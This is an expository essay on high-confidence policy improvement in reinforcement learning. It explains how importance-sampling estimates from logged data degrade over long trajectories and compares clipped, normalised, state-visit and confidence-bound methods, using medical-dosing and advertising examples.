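# High-confidence policy improvement with importance sampling, and the truncation of trajectories

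## Policies, returns and the reweighting of old data

High-confidence policy improvement is the problem of replacing a decision rule already in use with a better one, when the only evidence about the new rule is a log of what happened under the old one. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions and the rewards that follow. For example, a website has a rule for choosing which advertisement a returning visitor sees, and a hospital has a rule, mostly unwritten, for how much sedative a patient gets and when to change the dose. An algorithm can search the records from either rule to find a new rule that looks better. But nobody has tried the new rule yet, and a bad one loses money for the website or may hurt the hospital's patients.

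*Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) starts with the treatment of a sometimes fatal disease, for which doctors already follow some policy. Thomas counts a switch to a new policy as safe only when the data show, with a small and stated chance of error, that patients will do no worse under it on average. Meeting that standard requires an estimate of how well the untried policy would do and a bound on how far off that estimate could be.

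Even the estimate takes some work, because a log of decisions shows only what followed the dose the doctor gave, not what would have followed a different dose. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, contrast this with testing an image classifier, where one can count the mistakes on a set of labelled pictures because the right label doesn't depend on the classifier's prediction.

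Importance sampling, a technique from statistics, deals with this by giving more weight to runs in which the old policy happened to act as the new one would, and less weight to runs that the new policy would rarely produce. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) brought the technique to reinforcement learning.

### The decision process

The usual model is a Markov decision process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over the first state, the probability P(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. A trajectory τ is one run of states,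 actions and rewards (s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁ and so on) from a start state to a last step.

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discount for its step:

G(τ) = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The sum runs over T steps, where T is the horizon. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it arrives; at γ = 0.9 a reward at step 10 is multiplied by about 0.35. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read studies of this kind, links the choice of γ to the goal of treatment, since a factor near 1 favours long-term outcomes such as survival and a factor near 0 favours quick physiological improvement. Policies are compared by their expected return J(π), which is the average return over all the trajectories that π could produce, weighted by their probability.

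Even a messy clinical problem can be described in terms of states, actions and returns. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) used the records of 2,531 intensive care admissions and divided each stay into six-hour steps. The state was a set of 35 measurements and treatments, the action was the dose of the sedative dexmedetomidine, and the return depended on whether the patient developed delirium. The records contained 42,863 steps, so the average trajectory was about 17 decisions long.

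The behaviour policy is the one that produced the data. The target policy is the one whose expected return we want to estimate or improve. The baseline policy is the one currently in use, whose expected return a replacement must at least match. The behaviour and baseline policies are often the same (doctors' existing habits, for example), but a firm may have logs from several retired policies and want to beat its current one.

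### Reweighting whole trajectories

Write b for the behaviour policy and π for the target policy. The probability that π produces a given trajectory is a product with one factor for the start, and then a factor for each action and each transition:

p(τ|π) = d(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

Here d(s₀) is the probability of starting in s₀. The expected return of the target policy is the sum, over all trajectories, of p(τ|π) · G(τ). There are no trajectories from π to average, only trajectories from b. So multiply and divide each term by p(τ|b):

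J(π) = Σ p(τ|π) · G(τ) = Σ p(τ|b) · [p(τ|π) / p(τ|b)] · G(τ)

The right-hand side is an average over trajectories from the behaviour policy, which are the ones in the log. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight w(τ), which is how many times as likely the trajectory is under the target policy as under the behaviour policy. The estimate of J(π) is the plain mean of w(τ) · G(τ) over all n trajectories in the log.

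This would be useless if computing the weight required the transition probabilities, since nobody knows how a patient's body or a customer's mood will move from one state to the next. But those probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator. The start probability d(s₀) cancels, each P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) cancels, and what remains is

w(τ) = [π(a₀|s₀) / b(a₀|s₀)] · [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] · …

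with one ratio of action probabilities per step. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) notes that the probability of a trajectory stopping at a given point cancels too. Thomas proves the cancellation for the harder setting in which the policy sees only a partial or noisy observation of the state; the probabilities of the observations drop out in the same way. So the method needs no model of the environment at all, which is its main attraction.

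The cancellation assumes that the new policy will run in the same environment that produced the log. Thomas gives two cases where it does not. A robot may have worn down since it collected the data, and bacteria may have become resistant to a drug that used to work. In the second case, the old records make the drug look better than it now is, and reweighting the actions cannot correct for that.

### A three-step example

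An example process has a single state and two actions, A and B. Action A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. The behaviour policy picks A half the time, and the target policy picks it 80% of the time. The horizon is three steps and, for now, γ = 1.

Suppose the log contains the trajectory A, B, A. Each A contributes a ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the B contributes 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the weight is 1.6 × 0.4 × 1.6 = 1.024. The return is 2, so this trajectory enters the average as 2.048. The trajectory A, A, A has a weight of 1.6³ = 4.096 and a return of 3, so it enters as 12.288, although the largest possible return in this process is 3.

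There are eight possible trajectories, and the weight depends only on how many times A occurs, so the whole calculation is short enough to check by hand.

| Times A occurs | Probability under behaviour policy | Probability under target policy | Weight | Return | Contribution to the estimate's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.096 | 0.256 | 1 | 0.096 |
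| 2 | 0.375 | 0.384 | 1.024 | 2 | 0.768 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.512 | 4.096 | 3 | 1.536 |

The last column is the product of the behaviour probability, the weight and the return. It adds up to 2.4, which is the correct expected return for the target policy, since that policy earns an average of 0.8 per step for three steps. The behaviour policy's expected return is only 1.5.

Importance sampling is unnecessary for a problem this small, because one can read the rewards for A and B from the log and calculate the value of any policy from them. The example is useful here because the exact answers are available for comparison. Jiang and Xie use a nearly identical process, with one state and two actions, to criticize importance sampling for treating every sequence of actions as a separate case even though all of them pass through the same state. Because the method ignores states, it still works when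 the state is hard to observe or model.

### When the estimate is right on average

An estimator's bias is the difference between its average over many repetitions of the whole data collection and the true value, and an estimator is unbiased if that difference is zero. The derivation above shows that the importance-sampling estimate is unbiased as long as the behaviour policy gives some probability to every action the target policy might take. Otherwise, some of the target policy's trajectories can never appear in the log, and the sum leaves them out.

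*RL-PLUS* (2025) shows that the bias from this omission is minus the part of the target policy's expected return that comes from the missing trajectories. If the behaviour policy in the example always picked B on the third step, every trajectory ending in A would be missing. Those trajectories account for 2.08 of the target policy's expected return of 2.4, so the estimate would average 0.32. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026), which uses a related estimator that reweights visits to state-action pairs, points out that more trajectories from the same behaviour policy do not guarantee the right answer when that policy never tries what the target policy does.

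Thomas shows that if returns cannot be negative, missing trajectories can only lower the average estimate. This makes the failure less serious for safety, since a good policy may be rejected but the missing data will not make a poor policy look good. The formula in *RL-PLUS* implies that missing trajectories with negative returns raise the average estimate instead, so the scaling of the rewards matters. The practical remedy is to make the behaviour policy somewhat random from the start. Jiang and Xie report that operators of one-step systems such as recommenders often add a small amount of random choice so that their logs will be usable later.

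The weights also need the behaviour policy's action probabilities. An advertising system can log them, but doctors do not record the probability with which they chose a dose, so it has to be estimated. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual advice to fit the behaviour policy to the data and put the fitted probabilities in the denominator. *PERRY* (2025) assumes known probabilities in its theory, then applies its methods to data where they have to be estimated. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* averaged what clinicians had done in each state, then checked whether the resulting policy implied the death rate observed in a held-out group of patients. This check is sensible, but the proof of unbiasedness assumes the true probabilities and does not apply to fitted ones.

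### How far off a single estimate can be

An estimator that is right on average can still produce a single estimate that is far from the truth. Variance is the average squared distance of an estimate from its mean. Mean squared error is the average squared distance of an estimate from the truth, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

In the three-step example, the reweighted return of a single trajectory has a variance of about 14.7, whereas a return from running the target policy itself would have a variance of 0.48. A naive estimate that ignores the change of policy and averages the old returns has a variance of only 0.75 per trajectory, but it also has a bias of −0.9 that more data does not reduce. The variance of each estimate is inversely proportional to the number of trajectories, so the naive estimate has the lower mean squared error up to 17 trajectories and importance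 sampling has the lower error from 18 onwards. With 100 trajectories, the mean squared errors are about 0.15 for importance sampling and 0.82 for the naive estimate.

Eighteen is a small number, but the example has only three steps and two fairly similar policies. The variance rises with the distance between the policies and, usually, with the number of steps. Thomas ran a larger test on a four-by-four grid, where an agent moves for up to 100 steps and returns lie between 0 and 1. The behaviour policy moved at random, and the target policy was much better, with a true expected return of about 0.900. The importance-sampling estimate from 500,000 trajectories was also 0.900, but about 70% of the individual reweighted returns were close to zero, and the largest was above 68. Someone with only a few of those trajectories would probably have concluded that the target policy was very poor.

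The sedation study had this problem with real patients. Lee and colleagues evaluated their learned dosing policy with a variant of importance sampling that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of trajectories. On the 2,531 admissions, the learned policy scored −0.475, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.197 to 1.222, against 0.283 for the clinicians. They calculated that the reweighted records carried about as much information as 3.33 admissions. On 274 admissions from a second hospital, the learned policy scored higher than the clinicians, at 0.923 against −0.251. A different method, which fits a model of future reward to the records, favoured the learned policy in both hospitals. Lee and colleagues gave weight to that agreement but called for further evaluation. The reweighted data alone do not seem to be enough to determine which policy is better.

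A cautious user of such data wants a one-sided confidence bound, which is a number computed from the log that lies at or below the true expected return with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance of error. At δ = 0.05, if the whole data collection were repeated many times, the number would be too high in at most 5% of the repetitions. The bound is one-sided because the user fears only switching to a policy that is worse than it looked. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) derived such a bound from importance-weighted returns in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*.

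Most methods for getting a tighter bound try to limit the effect of large weights, and two of them have names that are easy to confuse. Clipping, which Murphy calls truncation, caps a weight at a chosen value and keeps the trajectory at its full length. Truncating a trajectory, as Jiang and Xie use the term, means ending it, or the part of it that counts, before the horizon.

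## How importance weights behave as trajectories get longer

In the three-step example, importance sampling had a lower error than the naive average of old returns once the log held 18 trajectories. If the same two policies run for ten steps, importance sampling needs about 207 trajectories to have the lower error. At fifty steps it needs about 47 million. The number grows because the weights vary far more over longer trajectories, even though the rewards are no harder to estimate.

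### The second moment and the effective sample size

Whatever the two policies are, the importance weights have a mean of 1 under the behaviour policy, provided that policy can produce every trajectory the target policy can. Weighting p(τ|b) by p(τ|π)/p(τ|b) and summing just adds up the target policy's probabilities. What changes from one pair of policies to another is the mean of the squared weights, or second moment:

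d2 = Σ p(τ|b) · w(τ)²

The weights have mean 1 and mean square d2, so their variance is d2 − 1. If the two policies agree, every weight is 1, so d2 is also 1.

The symbol d2 comes from the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the sum above, and d2 is its exponential. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018) state in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* that the mean of the weights raised to any power α equals the exponentiated divergence of order α. This is correct for α = 2, the case they rely on, but for other orders the exponentiated divergence has to be raised to the power α − 1. Some papers instead use the chi-squared divergence, which equals d2 − 1.

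The second moment also limits the variance of the estimate. Each trajectory contributes w(τ) · G(τ), and if no return is larger in size than G_max, the mean square of that product is at most G_max² · d2. For the average over n trajectories, this gives:

variance of the estimate ≤ G_max² · d2 / n

In the three-step example, d2 is about 2.52 and the largest return is 3, so the bound on the variance for a single trajectory is 22.6, while the true variance is 14.7.

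With n trajectories from the target policy, the same argument gives G_max²/n. The reweighted log is therefore about as informative as n/d2 on-policy trajectories, and n/d2 is called the effective sample size. Since d2 is rarely known, the effective sample size is usually estimated by scaling the observed weights to sum to 1 and taking the reciprocal of the sum of their squares. The figure of 3.33 admissions in the sedation study is an effective sample size.

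### Why the second moment multiplies

A trajectory's weight is the product of one ratio per step, so the squared weight is the product of the squared ratios. In the running example, the behaviour policy chooses A or B with equal probability, and the mean squared ratio at each step is 0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36. This mean is the same whatever happened earlier, so each extra step multiplies d2 by 1.36.

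| Steps | d2 | Effective sample size of 1,000 trajectories | Trajectories needed for an effective sample size of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 735 | 136 |
| 3 | 2.52 | 398 | 252 |
| 10 | 21.6 | 46 | 2,165 |
| 20 | 469 | 2.1 | 46,900 |
| 50 | 4.75 million | 0.0002 | 475 million |

With more than one state, the factor depends on the state. Raising the worst state's factor to the power T gives an upper bound on d2. Metelli and colleagues consider this bound extremely conservative, since few trajectories spend all their time in the worst state.

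The typical weight shrinks as the second moment grows. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that, under mild conditions, the weight of a trajectory tends to zero exponentially fast as the horizon grows, even though the mean weight stays at 1. In the running example, the typical weight falls by a factor of 0.8 per step. A typical fifty-step trajectory from the behaviour policy contains 25 A's and has a weight of about 0.000014. More than half of the mean weight comes from trajectories with at least 40 A's, which the behaviour policy produces about once in 84,000 trajectories. A log of 1,000 trajectories will almost certainly contain none of these, and the estimate will then be much too low.

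The problem is also hard to detect from the same log. About two-thirds of d2 at fifty steps comes from trajectories with 47 or more A's, which occur about once in 54 billion trajectories, so an estimate of d2 from any realistic log leaves them out. The estimated effective sample size cannot fall below 1, while the true value for 1,000 trajectories is 0.0002. A low estimated effective sample size is a good reason to distrust the result, but a high one is weak evidence that the result is reliable.

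*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates the exact variance of the weights in a simulated problem. It is 2.8 at 4 steps, 256 at 16 steps and 5.8 billion at 64 steps, growing by a factor of about 1.43 per step. Yet the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower at 64 steps than at 32, even though the true variance is higher. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), the weights often became too large for the computer to represent and were treated as infinite, particularly when squared. Replacing the infinite values with substitutes gave misleading results. The paper advises great scepticism about any conclusion drawn once this happens, which seems right.

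A target policy that stays very close to the behaviour policy avoids the explosion. Jiang and Xie bound the estimation error using the largest ratio of action probabilities at any step, raised to the power T. Their bound stays under control if that ratio exceeds 1 by no more than a constant divided by T. The second moment allows somewhat larger changes. If the target policy in the example picks A with probability 0.5 + ε, the factor per step is 1 + 4ε², so a small change in the policy has a much smaller effect on d2. To keep d2 at 2, the target policy can pick A about 56% of the time over fifty steps, but only 53% of the time over two hundred. A log of long trajectories can therefore support small changes to a policy, but seldom a very different policy.

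### Continuous actions

Robots and other control systems often choose an action, such as a motor's torque, from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. If the two policies have the same variance σ² and their means differ by Δ, each step multiplies d2 by exp(Δ²/σ²). A difference of one standard deviation multiplies d2 by 2.72 at each step, or by about 22,000 over ten steps. With a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, it takes a hundred steps to multiply d2 by 2.72.

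If the variances differ, d2 can be infinite after a single step. It is finite only when the target policy's variance is less than twice the behaviour policy's. Otherwise, the target policy takes extreme actions so much more often than the behaviour policy that the squared weights have no finite mean. Metelli and colleagues' main text states the condition in terms of standard deviations, as σ_P < 2σ_Q, where P is the target and Q the behaviour distribution. The formula in their appendix requires σ_P² < 2σ_Q², so the target's standard deviation must be less than about 1.41 times the behaviour policy's. A target policy with 1.5 times the standard deviation would meet the main text's condition but still have an infinite d2.

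This matters when an algorithm searches for a better policy, because the search may well try a more exploratory one. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* also warns that the variance of the weights can easily diverge for Gaussian policies. When it does, the estimate is still right on average, but the variance bound above is infinite, so it can't be used to work out how many trajectories would be enough.

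### Weighting each reward separately

Whole-trajectory weighting is wasteful because it multiplies the first reward by ratios from actions that came after it. Those later actions cannot have affected that reward. Per-decision importance sampling, which Precup and colleagues introduced, multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to its own step:

estimate from one trajectory = Σ γᵗ · rₜ · [π(a₀|s₀)/b(a₀|s₀)] · … · [π(aₜ|sₜ)/b(aₜ|sₜ)]

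The later ratios have a mean of 1 given everything that came before, so leaving them out does not change the estimate's average. The method needs no extra data or assumptions. In the running example it reduces the variance greatly, but the variance still grows exponentially with trajectory length. The table gives the variance of the estimate from a single trajectory, with γ = 1. The state-visit column is for a method explained later.

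| Steps | Whole-trajectory weights | Per-decision weights | State-visit weights | Running the target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1,866 | 279 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 10.5 billion | 92 million | 32 | 8 |

Per-decision weights can also increase the variance of the estimate. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill built a two-step process in which the variance is 0.2304 with whole-trajectory weights and 0.2688 with per-decision weights. Dropping the later ratios never increases the variance of a single reward's term, but the estimate is a sum of these terms, and the covariances between them can rise by more than their separate variances fall. Liu et al. prove that per-decision weighting cannot have the higher variance if the weights and the weighted rewards are positively correlated. They expect this correlation when the target policy favours trajectories with high rewards,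 as a nearly optimal policy would.

If γ is close to 1 and rewards keep arriving, the variance of the per-decision estimate still grows exponentially with the horizon. If discounting shrinks late rewards faster than the weights grow, the variance grows at most with the square of the horizon. In the running example, the growth rate changes at γ ≈ 0.857, where a reward ten steps away counts for about a fifth of an immediate one. Such heavy discounting may suit some problems, but hardly one in which the outcome of interest is whether a patient survives. Shortening the horizon also limits the weights, but it ignores late rewards.

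### Normalising and clipping the weights

Lee and colleagues used self-normalised (or weighted) importance sampling in the sedation study. This method divides by the sum of the weights, so its estimate is a weighted average of observed returns. The estimate therefore cannot exceed the largest observed return, and its variance is always finite. Jiang and Li (2015) write in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that when the user wants a single number, the most practical importance-sampling estimator is a version that normalises the weights separately at each step.

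Normalising the weights biases the estimate. With one trajectory in the log, the weight cancels and the estimate is just the return the old policy got. The bias disappears as the log grows, and Metelli and colleagues show that it is at most G_max times the square root of (d2 − 1)/n, or 2 · G_max if that is smaller. For 1,000 ten-step trajectories in the running example, this bound is 1.4, and the true expected return is 8. At fifty steps the bound is 100, which is uninformative because no return can be above 50. Normalising prevents absurd estimates, but it doesn't make up for trajectories missing from the log. With long horizons, one trajectory often has nearly all the weight, so the estimate is close to that trajectory's return.

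Clipping the weights at a cap c keeps the mean squared weight at or below c, however long the trajectories are, but it also biases the estimate. In the fifty-step example, clipping the weights at 100 gives an estimate that averages about 5.6, although the target policy's true expected return is 40 and the behaviour policy's is 25. The target policy would therefore look much worse than the behaviour policy even though it is much better. When returns cannot be negative, clipping cannot raise the average estimate, so clipped weights can still be used safely to compute a lower confidence bound on the target policy's expected return.

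### Weighting visits to states

All the methods so far treat a trajectory as a chain of choices and pay for every link. But the expected return depends only on how often a policy visits each state and what it does there. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, use this to avoid the long product. They weight each reward by

[d_π(s) / d_b(s)] · [π(a|s) / b(a|s)]

where d_π(s) and d_b(s) are the shares of time, discounted if γ is below 1, that the two policies spend in state s. There is one ratio for the state and one for the action, whatever the length of the trajectory.

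In one example, the states are arranged in a circle. One policy usually moves clockwise, and the other moves anticlockwise with the same probability. Their trajectories differ so much that whole-trajectory weights have a variance that grows exponentially with trajectory length. Yet both policies spend the same share of time in every state, so the ratio of their state-visit frequencies is 1, and the weight depends only on the ratio for the current action. The running example has a single state, so its state ratio is also 1, which is why the state-visit column in the table grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

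Unlike the trajectory weight, the state ratio does not reduce to known quantities. It depends on the transition probabilities, so it has to be estimated from the data. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* does this with a consistency condition. In the undiscounted case, the correct state ratio at a state s′ equals the average, over all logged transitions into s′, of the state ratio at the start of the transition times its action ratio. In a large problem the log may contain only one transition into s′, so the method instead takes the difference between this product and the state ratio at s′, multiplies it by a test function of s′, and averages over all transitions. It then chooses the state ratios that minimize the worst mismatch, meaning the largest such average over a class of test functions. If that class contains the target policy's true value function (its expected future reward from each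 state), the worst mismatch also bounds the error in the estimated return, leaving aside sampling error.

The experiments used a taxi simulation with 2,000 states, a pendulum and a traffic-light simulator. In the discounted taxi task, the state-visit estimates improved as trajectories got longer, while estimates from trajectory weights got worse. In the undiscounted version, the new method did almost as well as running the target policy.

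Still, state-visit weights are not always better on short problems. In the two-step process above, their variance is 0.32, the highest of the three, even with exact ratios. For long horizons, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that the variance grows no faster than T² if the state and action ratios are bounded and the visit distributions satisfy a smoothness condition. No slower growth can be guaranteed in general. For example, if the first action decides whether every later reward is 1 or 0, half the trajectories from a random behaviour policy give an estimate of zero and the other half give twice the true return. These results assume that the true ratios are known, and errors in estimated ratios add to the mean squared error. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) adds an estimate of the value function, which reduces the bias but does not guarantee a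 lower variance.

### Whether any method can avoid the growth

The failure of one estimator does not show that the data are inadequate. Jiang and Li therefore asked what the best possible unbiased estimator could do. They considered a process shaped like a tree, in which every different history leads to a different state and the only reward comes at the end. There, the variance of any unbiased estimator from one trajectory is at least

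Σ over steps of the mean of [(weight up to the previous step)² × (variance of the next state's value)]

This is a Cramér–Rao bound, a standard lower limit in statistics. It includes the squared weights, so it grows about as fast as d2 if the environment stays random at late steps. Reweighting cannot remove this limit without further assumptions.

If the environment is deterministic, the bound is zero. Jiang and Li's doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction of the value and uses importance weights only to correct it. If the prediction is perfect, the estimator's variance equals the bound for tree-shaped processes. In the running example, every trajectory would then give exactly 2.4. With a poor prediction, the estimate is still unbiased as long as the prediction comes from separate data, but its variance can be large again.

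The lower limit also changes if different histories can lead to the same state. Jiang and Li show that squared ratios of state-action visits then replace the squared trajectory weights, and these ratios need not grow with the horizon. For processes with finitely many states, *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) derives an upper bound for state-visit weighting that closely resembles this limit. That method had a mean squared error of order T³/n. In *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Yin and Wang (2020) modified it to reach the theoretical limit of order T²/n for large logs, if the number of actions is also finite.

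The main way to avoid this exponential growth requires that the observed state contain everything relevant to what happens next, and that the behaviour policy visit the states and actions that the target policy visits. The second requirement can also become exponentially harder to meet as trajectories get longer. Jiang and Xie give the example of a deterministic tree in which each policy follows its own path. With two actions and fifty steps, there are about 10¹⁵ paths, and no data distribution can cover them all well.

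Very large state spaces need a third assumption, because no log covers every state and the method must generalise from some states to others. Jiang and Xie get an error bound without the exponential by assuming Bellman completeness. This means that for any function in the class used to model values, the immediate reward plus the discounted value that function gives the next state under the target policy is also a function in the class. The condition is demanding, but without it a standard method for fitting values can diverge even with infinite data and a class that contains the correct answer. Enlarging the class does not reliably help, since a larger class may violate the condition more. Researchers had not settled how to measure coverage even for linear models when Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, proposed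 a measure that recovers several earlier ones as special cases.

The exponential dependence on trajectory length returns when states are hidden. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, describes a walk along two corridors that look identical. The first move leads to one or the other, depending on an unknown feature of the environment, and the only evidence of which one is a noisy final reward. Gates along the way reset which corridor the walker is in and so erase that evidence. The target policy never uses a gate. The behaviour policy takes every action with probability at least 1/6 and visits both corridors often, but its choices depend on its past actions, and it rarely avoids the gates all the way to the end.

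Jajoo proves that every estimator, biased or not, needs a number of episodes that grows like 1.5^T, where T is the number of steps. Getting within 1/8 of the true value with 90% probability takes 43 episodes at 4 steps and 143,982 at 24 steps. *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026) avoids exponential growth in some problems with hidden states by assuming that similar beliefs about the hidden state lead to similar outcomes. Jajoo's process does not meet the conditions such results need. The difficulty comes from the missing information rather than the length of the walk. If the lane is visible in the log at the second step, four episodes are enough for any number of steps.

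## Lower confidence bounds on the return of an untried policy

Thomas and colleagues gave the name "high-confidence off-policy evaluation" to the problem of computing a lower confidence bound on the target policy's expected return from a log. If the bound is 5.2 with δ = 0.05 and the baseline policy has an expected return of 5, the log supports switching to the target policy, though in a fairly narrow sense.

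### What a 95% bound asserts

The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct lower bound over repeated data collections. It is not the probability that this policy earns at least 5.2, which also depends on how plausible a return that high was before anyone saw the data.

The bound also applies to the average return, so a policy with a high lower bound can still produce some terrible runs. For one-step decisions, *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) bounds the error in the whole estimated reward distribution, which suits a user who cares about the worst outcomes.

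A low bound may only reflect too little data, so it does not show that a policy is bad. For deployment to be considered safe, the lower end of the interval has to exceed the behaviour policy's value. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a narrow interval centred above that value as a sign of safety, but the lower end of such an interval can still fall below it.

The guarantee also requires the analyst to fix the target policy before looking at the data used to compute the bound, because the best-looking of many candidates probably owes some of its estimated return to luck. The environment must also stay the same. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, warn that the guarantee is only approximate if the environment changes, and note that firms often retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason.

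### When one weight can be enormous

Write X for the reweighted return of a trajectory, w(τ) · G(τ). If X always lies between 0 and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) ≥ (mean of X) − b · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The penalty depends on the largest value X could take, however rarely it occurs. In the running example with ten steps, a trajectory of ten A's has a weight of about 110 and a return of 10, so b is about 1,100. With 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 42.6. The target policy's true expected return is 8, so a typical bound is about −35, even though returns cannot be negative. Showing that the target policy beats the behaviour policy, whose expected return is 5, would take about 200,000 trajectories.

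Bernstein's inequality uses the variance as well. The version that Thomas and colleagues started from replaces the unknown variance with the sample variance, and b then enters the penalty divided by n instead of by √n. This helps, but not when b is in the billions. Thomas and colleagues compared several bounds using the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill. They used 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The reweighted returns had a mean of 0.191 and a maximum of about 316.

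| Method | 95% lower bound | What the penalty depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 | Largest possible reweighted return |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 | Sample variance and largest possible reweighted return |
| Anderson | 0.055 | The whole sample, including its largest value |
| Clipped empirical Bernstein | 0.154 | Sample variance after clipping, and the cap |

The paper puts the largest possible reweighted return at about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion, although the first two bounds imply about 1.5 billion. Either figure is large enough to make those two bounds useless. Anderson's bound avoids this problem, but it requires all the trajectories to come from a single behaviour policy.

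### Clipping the reweighted returns

The last row of the table is the bound that Thomas and colleagues proposed. It replaces each X with Y = min(X, c), where c is a chosen cap. With the same cap for every trajectory, the bound is

J(π) ≥ (mean of Y) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2 · (sample variance of Y) · ln(2/δ) / n)

Y is never larger than X, so the mean of Y is at most the mean of X, which is at most J(π). Any valid lower bound on the mean of Y is therefore also valid for J(π).

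The proof requires non-negative returns, so that every Y lies between 0 and c. If rewards can be negative, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* advises shifting and rescaling the returns using a known lower limit, then converting the bound back. Skipping this step could be dangerous, because nothing would limit the effect of a rare trajectory with a huge weight and a very bad return.

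Lowering the cap c shrinks the penalty but also cuts off more of the estimate. The cap must be independent of the data used to compute the bound, or the analyst could pick whichever value made the policy look best. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside 1/20 of the trajectories to choose it. For each possible c, they use the mean and variance of this sample to predict the bound that the other 19/20 would give, and they choose the c with the highest prediction. They call the scheme ad hoc, and they chose the fraction 1/20 based on preliminary experiments. In the mountain-car data, the best cap was about 100.

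In the ten-step example with 1,000 trajectories, the best cap is about 55 and a typical bound, calculated from the exact mean and variance instead of sample values, is about 3.5. Without clipping, the same inequality gives about −5. The clipped bound is still below the behaviour policy's return of 5. Raising it above 5 takes about 3,000 trajectories, compared with 200,000 using Hoeffding's inequality, for a new policy that is 60% better than the behaviour policy.

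Smaller improvements need much more data. Thomas and colleagues built a simulator from the records of a large company's website, where a policy chose between two classes of advertisement over 20 steps. The old policy earned an average of 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22 with up to 20 million trajectories. The clipped bound reached 0.077 with 2 million, just enough to show an improvement, and 0.0803 with 5 million. They then added another million trajectories by running the new policy in the simulator. The paper gives the resulting bound as 0.81, presumably a misprint for 0.081.

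The site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect 2 million trajectories in days or weeks, which a hospital could not do.

### Student's t-test and the bootstrap

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* also gives two methods that are less demanding than the clipped bound. One is Student's t-test, which subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the mean of X. The multiplier comes from a standard table and is about 1.65 for a large log and δ = 0.05. Unlike the clipped bound, the test also assumes that the mean of X is normally distributed. Its distribution approaches normal as the log grows, provided the variance is finite, but a given log may be too small. For the 1,000 ten-step trajectories, the t-test typically gives a bound of about 5.75, which would support a switch that the clipped bound does not.

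The bootstrap assumes that the log is representative of the population it came from. A computer draws n trajectories from the log at random, with replacement, takes their mean, and repeats this 2,000 times. The simplest version uses the fifth percentile of those means as the 95% lower bound. Thomas and colleagues use a version called BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), which shifts the percentile to allow for bias and skew. They note that medical researchers commonly use it, but that its error rate can exceed δ.

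"High Confidence Policy Improvement" tests all three methods on samples from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail. Sample sizes ranged from 20 to 2,000, with 100,000 trials and an allowed error rate of 5%. The clipped bound never exceeded the true mean. The t-test's error rate was below 5% for small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% at all sample sizes.

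The test seems too easy to be conclusive. Skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, is about 1.4 for that gamma distribution and about 17 for the reweighted returns in the ten-step example. The long tail is also on the right, which suits a lower bound. An unusually large value raises the mean, but it raises the standard error too, so the t-test's bound is seldom too high.

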